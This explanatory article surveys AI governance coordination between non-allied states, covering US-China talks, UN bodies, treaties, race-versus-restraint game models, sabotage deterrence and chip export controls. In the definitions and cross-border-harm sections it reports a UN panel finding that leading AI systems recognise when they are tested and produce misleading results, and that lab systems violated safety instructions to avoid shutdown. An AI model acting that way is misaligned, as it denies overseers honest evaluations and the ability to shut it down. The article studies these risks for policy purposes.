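# International coordination on AI governance beyond traditional alliances: prospects and obstacles

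## What coordination beyond alliances means and who would take part

International coordination on AI governance beyond traditional alliances is the effort by states that are not allies to agree on rules, tests or limits for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China matter most, because their companies build almost all of the leading models. The effort also involves many governments, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, whose citizens use AI that foreign companies built. Since late 2023 diplomats have worked on it at summits, in United Nations bodies, in a new organization in Shanghai and in direct talks between Washington and Beijing. By December 2026 they had produced shared scientific reports, regular meetings and a promise to set up a channel for warning of accidents. They had not agreed on a binding limit on both American and Chinese models.

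### Definitions

AI systems infer from the data they receive how to produce outputs such as predictions, text or decisions. This roughly follows the definition in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a 40-member expert body that the General Assembly created in 2025. Some systems do one job, such as reading X-rays. General-purpose models can do, or adapt to, a wide range of jobs, and frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The frontier moves every few months, so negotiators who want a rule for frontier models need a measure that changes with it. Possible measures include training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

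AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that steer how people build and use AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports the UN panel's finding that more than 40 types of governance instrument exist worldwide, most of them voluntary and at company level. Governments that negotiate internationally may therefore have little domestic law to build on. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order states explicitly that it does not impose compulsory licensing (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

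The two main parties, the United States and China, use different names for the technology. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while China's State Council called the same talks an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, and anyone who read the American announcement that way would think the agenda much narrower than it is.

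### Four things states can coordinate

Governments can coordinate information, safety standards, restraint and access to the technology. They differ in what they ask a government to give up.

Information includes evidence about what models can do, research on making them safe, and warnings of accidents. The best-developed example of sharing it is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union (EU) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each named an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports another example, the dialogue and incident channel that Washington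 and Beijing agreed to in September 2026. A state can share information without changing how it develops AI, but it must give up some secrecy, since proof that a model has a dangerous skill may also help others reproduce it.

A safety standard is an agreed requirement or test that a model must meet before or during use. It requires more of a government, which has to make its own companies comply. It also depends on tests that work. The UN panel judged evaluation methods underdeveloped and warned that leading systems are getting better at recognizing when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. Governments could therefore learn little from a model passing a test, even one they had agreed on in good faith.

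Restraint means that a state accepts a limit on developing or using AI that it could otherwise exceed, such as a ceiling on training compute. A government that accepts a ceiling will want verification, a way to check that others keep the agreement, because a rival might secretly exceed it. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to set up guardrails, which could mean limits, tests or only shared principles.

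Access concerns who can obtain chips, models, data and skills. Governments can widen it through capacity building (helping other countries use and govern AI) or narrow it through export controls. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organizers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The difference makes sense because a government whose country has no frontier developer has little to restrain and much to gain from access, so it has only a weak reason to join an agreement that offers nothing but safety rules.

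### Binding and non-binding agreements

States can put any of these into a binding or a non-binding text. A binding agreement, usually a treaty, creates duties under international law. Governments sign it, then ratify it under their own constitutions, and it enters into force once enough of them have ratified. The first binding treaty on AI, the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 European states, and at least three of them must be among the five ratifiers needed for the treaty to take effect. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories up to June 2026, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. It lists only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council member state.

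The convention also lets each party decide what to require of private companies, which build nearly all frontier models. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

Non-binding agreements depend on reputation and on the hope that others will reciprocate. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation, OECD recommendations have no legal force, but governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to try to carry them out. Such texts need no vote in a legislature, so governments can adopt them quickly and drop them just as quickly. Whether an agreement is legally binding doesn't determine whether compliance can be verified. A treaty may contain no means of checking, and two rivals could let each other's inspectors in under an informal arrangement.

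### The alliance-based forums and the states outside them

Alliance-based forums, whose members are mostly the United States and its partners, have done much of the detailed rule-writing. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and that October issued a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, counts 25 organizations that had reported on their compliance by May 2026. These organizations report to the OECD, a body of 38 mostly wealthy democracies. OECD staff check that a company has answered every question and is based in an eligible country, but they do not assess whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD also hosts the Global Partnership on Artificial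 Intelligence, which has 46 member countries and the EU. Existing members admit new ones by consensus, and applicants must show work on responsible AI "grounded in human rights", according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

China and Russia are not in the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership, and neither has signed the Council of Europe convention. India and Brazil are in the Global Partnership but have not signed the convention. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process has a wider circle of supporting governments, the Friends Group. In October 2025 its members included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria but not China, Russia, Brazil or South Africa (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025). By March 2026 the group had grown to 66 members, and Brazil attended its Tokyo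 meeting as an observer (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2026).

*Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, compared seven prominent initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, including many smaller states, took part in none. The Friends Group has since brought in some of those 118, but it asks them to support a code that the G7 had already written.

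### Who holds what

The UN panel cites estimates that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. All other countries share the remaining 10 percent. The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability score, and every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from an American developer. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. American developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, so the true gap may be larger, unless Chinese developers are holding back as much.

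China's strength is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest such model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. Developers choose which results to publish, so that count probably makes the model look better than it is. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models from any country have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

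A few other places control parts of the chip supply chain that both powers need. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines used to print them, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. These suppliers could make a limit on computing power easier to enforce, or undermine it by selling freely. The United States has tried to organize them through Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on chip and mineral supply that had 24 signatories by June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues.

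The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt. But these countries have markets, sites for data centers, and votes in the General Assembly, and they can decline to enforce rules that others wrote. The United States and China would need their help to enforce a limit if developers could avoid it by moving a training run to a third country.

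### Whether allies could manage the risks alone

The argument for coordinating beyond allies has three premises: some AI harms cross borders, capable developers work outside the alliances, and rules among allies do not bind those developers. If all three hold, an agreement among allies leaves part of the danger unaddressed even if every member complies.

Only some AI harms cross borders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) divides the risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) and systemic effects on society. A biased hiring program harms people where an employer uses it, and national law can deal with that. Malware or an engineered pathogen can start in one country and do damage in another, and so could an accident with an autonomous system. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated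 safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Open-weight models make the problem harder because their misuse is more difficult to prevent and trace, according to a summary of the Bengio report by IISD (2026), a sustainable development institute.

Suppose an American laboratory withholds a model because it is too good at breaking into computers. Going by Epoch AI's average lag, a model of similar general ability would be free to download about four months later, though the lag for hacking in particular could be shorter or longer. Allies could agree among themselves to use those months to repair software, but they could not stop the later release if it came from a Chinese company.

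Those who want like-minded states to set the rules first argue that governments with similar laws and existing trust can agree sooner, and that others will then adopt the result. In May 2024 Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, pledged to lead on global rules through a framework of like-minded nations (Nordot, 2024). The OECD's 2019 AI Principles are a precedent for wider adoption. In June of that year, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles based on them, according to the OECD. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a more forceful version of this view, whose proponents want a coalition of US-aligned democracies to stay ahead in AI and then press other states into a non-proliferation regime.

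The G20 precedent supports less than it seems to, because those principles were broad and non-binding, and no government had to stop doing anything or let anyone check its compliance. Like-minded states tried something firmer with the Council of Europe convention, but in almost two years 21 parties signed it and only one ratified it. The plan to stay ahead and bargain later depends on a lasting lead, but Amadori and colleagues note that the plan's own supporters regard China as a serious contender.

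The reply is most convincing for safety standards. Allies can develop a test, fix its faults and offer it to others, and little is lost if China adopts it a year later. The reply is less convincing for incident warnings and restraint, because Washington needs Beijing itself to report incidents or hold back, and an agreement among allies cannot secure that. Researchers at Brookings argue for several centers of governance working in parallel, so that a setback at one does not stop the others. Under that arrangement, a government can write standards with its allies while it negotiates limits with its rival.

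### Main dates, November 2023 to November 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | First AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley; the United States and China both sign its declaration | Bengio and colleagues |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI opens for signature | Dutch government's treaty database |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris | Tanner and colleagues |
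| July 2025 | China proposes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Tanner and colleagues |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue | UN panel |
| December 2025 | United States launches Pax Silica | Tanner and colleagues |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in India | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
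| July 2026 | First UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva | Tanner and colleagues |
| July 2026 | 29 states sign the agreement to establish WAICO, in Shanghai | Tanner and colleagues |
| September 2026 | United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Berkowitz |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI guardrails in Shenzhen | BigGo Finance |

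## Why rivals race, and when restraint is rational

Critics of a pause in frontier AI often accept that the United States and China would both be safer if both paused. As *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes their objection, each country would still do better by breaking an agreement to pause, so neither can risk making one. The objection holds under some assumptions and fails under others, and a simple game shows which assumptions matter.

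### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. Both can end up worse off even though neither wanted a fight. AI fits this pattern because the same model can do both civilian and military work. A model that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair its own networks and break into other people's, and a foreign government cannot tell from the model's abilities which use the owner intends.

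Commercial products can cause alarm too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It also cites evidence that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, maker of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, to wider American abilities. Washington limits China's access to advanced chips to protect an American lead, and Beijing has reason to see those limits as a plan to keep China weak.

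Public statements can have this effect too. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was in Shanghai when it came out, and a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (spring 2026).

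### The argument for racing

The case for racing has four premises:

1. A lead in frontier AI brings a lasting advantage.
2. Safety work costs speed.
3. The rival will not hold back.
4. If the rival did hold back, nobody outside could see it.

If all four are true, a state that restrains itself loses ground and gets nothing reliable in return. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by assuming that governments care more about being ahead of a rival than about absolute safety, because defeat by a rival is a more immediate danger than misaligned AI. Each side then cuts its alignment work to the minimum it can get away with.

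The belief that a lead in AI will last depends on the assumption that AI will take over AI research. As Amadori and colleagues describe the argument, once AI systems do most of the research, whoever has the best systems improves fastest, and the gap widens. The leader could then develop cyberweapons that disable a rival's nuclear forces, or defenses that stop its missiles. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who made this case in a widely read 2024 essay, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive.

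However, a January 2026 Lowy Institute article argues that Chinese laboratories could probably follow American ones closely to superintelligence. The United States would then lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence gave it a decisive advantage immediately. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on Epoch AI's index. This gap is consistent with the argument but doesn't settle it, because the argument is about what happens after AI takes over the research.

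The benefit of racing depends on whether the leader would pull away faster than the follower could copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from ideas spreading from the leader. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derived that share from the assumptions of a published scenario, not from measurement. If that estimate is roughly right, a leader could lengthen its lead considerably by keeping its methods secret, but would get little lasting benefit from speed if they leaked.

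Safety work does slow a laboratory down, since chips that are testing a model are not improving it. But the delay may be shorter than the argument assumes. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three competing laboratories that start with AI able to automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, they need 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that halves the share of its computing power used to make models more capable, from 50 to 25 percent, needs only 22.1 months, because its stock of chips keeps growing.

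Precautions that let laboratories keep racing may not add much safety, though. Gan starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project's scenario rather than an estimate. If every laboratory puts 25 percent of its compute into safety but keeps racing, the probability falls to 53.6 percent. A common rule that slows research at all three laboratories lowers it to 4.1 percent but lengthens the timeline from 18 months to 69. In September 2026, six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan expects no slowdown from the accord because it sets no limit on speed.

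So the second premise gives a country little reason to reject ordinary precautions, but strong reason to avoid unilateral limits that would change the odds. A country that adopted Gan's common rule alone would arrive more than four years late, a delay far longer than any lead it has.

### The dispute over whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that the US and China are racing to superintelligence. In 2025 he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks, and using China to justify it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese crash program like the Manhattan Project. China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and most of their influential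 advisers doubted that it was close. Beijing's main plan, the AI+ Initiative, aims to spread AI through the economy.

One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors updated the evidence in the Transformer article. In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the government has not concentrated the country's computing power in one project. The article also lists cases where American companies cited the race to resist regulation or ask for money. Opponents of a California safety bill warned in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

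Later writers disagree about whether AI competition is a race. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the contest with China is not a race and that a race would not be worth running. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and one between the United States and China. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions whether anyone can win it permanently.

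The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to develop AGI, but Transformer argues that these companies invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do. It compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Alibaba fits this comparison less well. Roussel and colleagues note that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

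Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is good on what Beijing has publicly said and funded, at least until March 2026, but it cannot rule out a secret program or a later change of mind. The third premise requires only that Chinese developers would continue if American ones stopped, not that China is racing toward superintelligence. Companies a few months behind would probably continue unless their government restrained them.

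If Beijing cares little about reaching superintelligence first, it would give up little by accepting a limit, and American negotiators should find it easier to persuade than the race argument predicts. Ó hÉigeartaigh also warns that the story of a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This is another example of the security dilemma, since China has a reason to start racing if it sees America racing for dominance.

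### What outsiders could see

Restraint is at least partly visible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that states cannot easily put them underground. A government could see from satellite pictures that a rival had stopped building data centers. Learning how the rival was using its existing chips would be harder and would take inspections or monitoring devices. Public models are also an out-of-date guide to a rival's capabilities, since developers hold back some of their newest ones. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. It is more accurate to say that cheating could stay hidden for a while, and how long it could stay hidden matters a great deal.

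### A two-state game

Suppose states A and B each choose once between restraint and racing, without first seeing the other's choice. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first in each pair.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or restrain themselves. If B restrains itself, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining itself. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining itself. Racing is better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 4 if both had restrained themselves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

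If the payoff for racing alone falls from 5 to 3, perhaps because the racer fears losing control of what it builds, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. If A believes that B will restrain itself with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 2/3. Two states that trust each other can hold back indefinitely, but without that trust they will race, even though both know they would prefer mutual restraint.

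A state can also reduce the harm it would suffer from a rival's betrayal, for instance by keeping the staff and chips it needs to resume work quickly. If restraining alone is worth 1 instead of 0, restraint is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average, and A needs only a probability above 1/2 that its rival will also restrain. Such preparations make an agreement easier to enter, although a suspicious rival may see them as preparations to cheat.

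A small change turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, since the payoff for racing alone only has to fall below 4. Suppose A thinks that racing alone carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. If the other payoffs stay the same, A only has to count catastrophe as a loss of about 7 points for the expected loss to outweigh the one-point gain from cheating.

Roussel and colleagues use the same 15 percent in a fuller model, where a catastrophe can be worse for a state than defeat by its rival. When governments expect a catastrophe to do very great harm, both pause voluntarily. When they expect little harm, both race, especially if neither is ahead. Intermediate levels of expected harm produce either a stag hunt or an asymmetric case, in which the leader pauses out of fear while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. A smaller prize for the winner makes a mutual pause easier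 to sustain. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but the team concedes that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited. They put their hope in rising public and expert concern.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows that whether restraint is rational depends heavily on the size of the prize. In its game, if no disaster follows, a player who alone skimps on safety earns about twice as much as each player in a safe pair. With a prize that large, and if players must commit to one policy throughout, unsafe development is the only stable outcome while the maximum disaster risk is below 51.5 percent, so a 15 percent risk would not deter them. Safe and unsafe development are both stable between 51.5 and 92.1 percent, and only safe development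 is stable above that.

### Repeated play and hidden cheating

Governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma, with its payoff of 5 for racing alone, repeats forever. Each state restrains itself until it discovers that the other has cheated, then races in every later round. The discount factor, d, is the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one.

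Keeping the agreement yields 4 in every round, for a total of 4/(1 − d). A side that cheats undetected for k rounds gets 5 in each of those rounds and 2 in every later one, for a total of [5(1 − d^k) + 2d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when 4 ≥ 5 − 3d^k, or d^k ≥ 1/3. This means d must be at least 0.33 if the rival notices after one round and at least 0.69 if it notices after three.

This result is reassuring, perhaps too reassuring. With monthly rounds, a government that discounts the future by 1 percent a month would keep the agreement even if cheating could stay hidden for nine years, so ordinary patience would be enough and verification could be slow.

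This result would not hold if one state could gain a decisive lead, because retaliation deters cheating only while the victim can still retaliate. If hidden cheating puts one state so far ahead that the other can no longer respond, the cheater never faces the rounds of retaliation, which are worth only 2. Cheating then beats restraint at every value of d, as long as the winner's position is worth at least 4 a round.

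Even a chance of such a lead makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose the rival notices after one round, but with probability q the cheat has already won by then and collects 5 in every later round. Restraint now requires d ≥ 1/[3(1 − q)]. With q at 1/2, d must be at least 0.67. Once q reaches 2/3, no amount of patience makes restraint rational. The first premise of the race argument therefore matters more than the others, and slow detection matters mainly because it gives a cheat time to win.

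Fear of a disaster that would end the game for both sides favors restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms whose models become dangerous when they get ahead of safety knowledge, which rises steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change on its own). When it is high, both firms racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and restraint can both be equilibria, as in the stag hunt.

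The boundaries between these cases are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to support restraint, because a firm that keeps to the pace of safety research gives up less growth when that research is faster.

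Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide new models for a fixed time before release. When the danger is in the middle range, restraint survives only if that time is short enough, but when the danger is high, it survives regardless of the length. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause. In his model, computing power doubles every six months even if no one uses it to train stronger AI, so a state that breaks the agreement later can move faster. At the start of a pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Two years later, it needs 5.74 months. With his illustrative costs of monitoring, both states would willingly keep the agreement for 18.9 months. A follower with as much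 compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the start, so an agreement becomes harder to sustain as China closes the gap in chips.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition erodes safety when teams cannot make agreements. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

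A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill decides the race, and when μ is low, teams can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate how much safety teams choose when they know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With no information, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning and chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams. With full information, the most capable team chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team no longer gains by cutting safety to catch up. A leader with maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level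 of 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk of disaster.

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

| Skill (μ) and enmity (e) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The risk is lower when enmity is lower or the technology rewards skill over corner-cutting. Adding teams usually raises it. With μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no information, the risk rises from zero with two teams to 60 percent with five. Surprisingly, the risk is always lowest when teams have no information. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to drop precautions if it sees a rival just behind. Full information can still be safer than private information when skill and enmity are both low, as in the last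 row.

The model leaves out the main benefit of openness in arms control, which is learning whether a rival has kept a promise, so its result is a weaker argument against openness than it seems. Its teams choose only once and cannot make promises, so they have no use for this knowledge. In the repeated game, it helps hold an agreement together. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with building trust. For negotiators, the two results together favor monitoring that shows whether a rival is obeying a limit while revealing as little as possible about how close the two sides are.

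### The case against deregulating to win

Governments can race by removing rules as well as by spending money. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the underlying belief that a country should give up safety oversight because every month of extra speed is worth more to its security than the oversight. Abiri accepts the goal of national security and asks whether deregulation serves it. He thinks that to do so, deregulation would have to produce a durable lead, remove a real drag on innovation and leave the country safer overall.

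He disputes that a lead would last, citing a gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. On innovation, he points to companies that say clear governance streamlines their work, and to research that found environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. He expects deregulation to weaken security by making cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then spreading the means of making bioweapons, and eventually leaving governments with AGI they cannot control. If every country deregulates for the same reasons, all of them become more vulnerable.

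Abiri's argument is strongest on security, because malware or a pathogen made with a careless country's AI can harm that country first. The evidence on innovation is less convincing for frontier AI. Car makers adapted to emission standards over years and could still sell cars, whereas a ceiling on training compute would forbid the product itself. Epoch AI still measures a lag, so the shrinking gap doesn't settle his point about the lead either. If abilities do spread within months, the case for racing is weaker, but domestic rules also protect a country less without an agreement abroad.

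### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states discourage rivals from racing by threatening to wreck their AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt formerly headed Google. Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI and in January 2025 had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

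Under MAIM, each power watches the other's most advanced projects and states what it would treat as a bid for dominance. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. A government that detected one would begin with covert sabotage. If the project continued, the government would escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. The threat is to stop a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

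In the game above, sabotage lowers the payoff for racing alone. If sabotage succeeds half the time, and leaves the racer with 2 when it does, racing alone yields 3.5 on average, less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Any success rate above one third would keep that average below 4.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND dispute this calculation. They argue that halting an AI program leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to an attack. If a state that halts also ends up with a payoff of 2, it does better to race and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply shows that threats can delay a race, but ending one also requires an agreement that makes restraint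 worthwhile.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI found that the greatest weakness is the red line, the point at which a state would attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can approach full automation without taking any step that clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a government needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

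MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm built to destroy centrifuges, probably damaged only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that a recursion would bring decisive superiority, because the two countries are probably only months apart. If they are right, neither side has much reason to attack or to race for a decisive lead.

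*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but warns that it could lead to war. If developers made their projects highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger of war comes from the race, not from their deterrence proposal, since no great power would accept a rival's attempt at total dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* also fears war, but concludes that visible restraint would serve American interests even if China gave nothing in return, because a preventive war with a rival of similar strength would badly harm the United States.

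MIRI would move the red line to an earlier stage that outsiders can observe, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja also want transparency and verification eventually, but they expect states to agree to inspections only under the pressure of mutual threats.

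## Export controls and disputes over copied models

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. Supporters of these export controls argue that they make an agreement on AI more likely, because they give the United States time and something to offer in negotiations. Critics answer that the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need.

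### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides which products need an export license. It rates AI chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. A company that wants to sell China a chip above the bureau's limit must apply for a license. Officials either judge each application on its merits or presume denial, in which case nearly every application fails.

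The rules apply well outside the United States. The U.S. government claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly all the advanced AI chips from Taiwan. Sellers also need a license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in any other country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

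Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to stop China from making the chips it cannot buy. According to Asia Times (2026), the United States barred sales of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to China in 2019 and extended the ban to an older high-end type in October 2023. In June 2026 the Commerce Department also put export controls on Anthropic's newest AI models, including Claude Fable 5. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities, according to Lawrence (2026).

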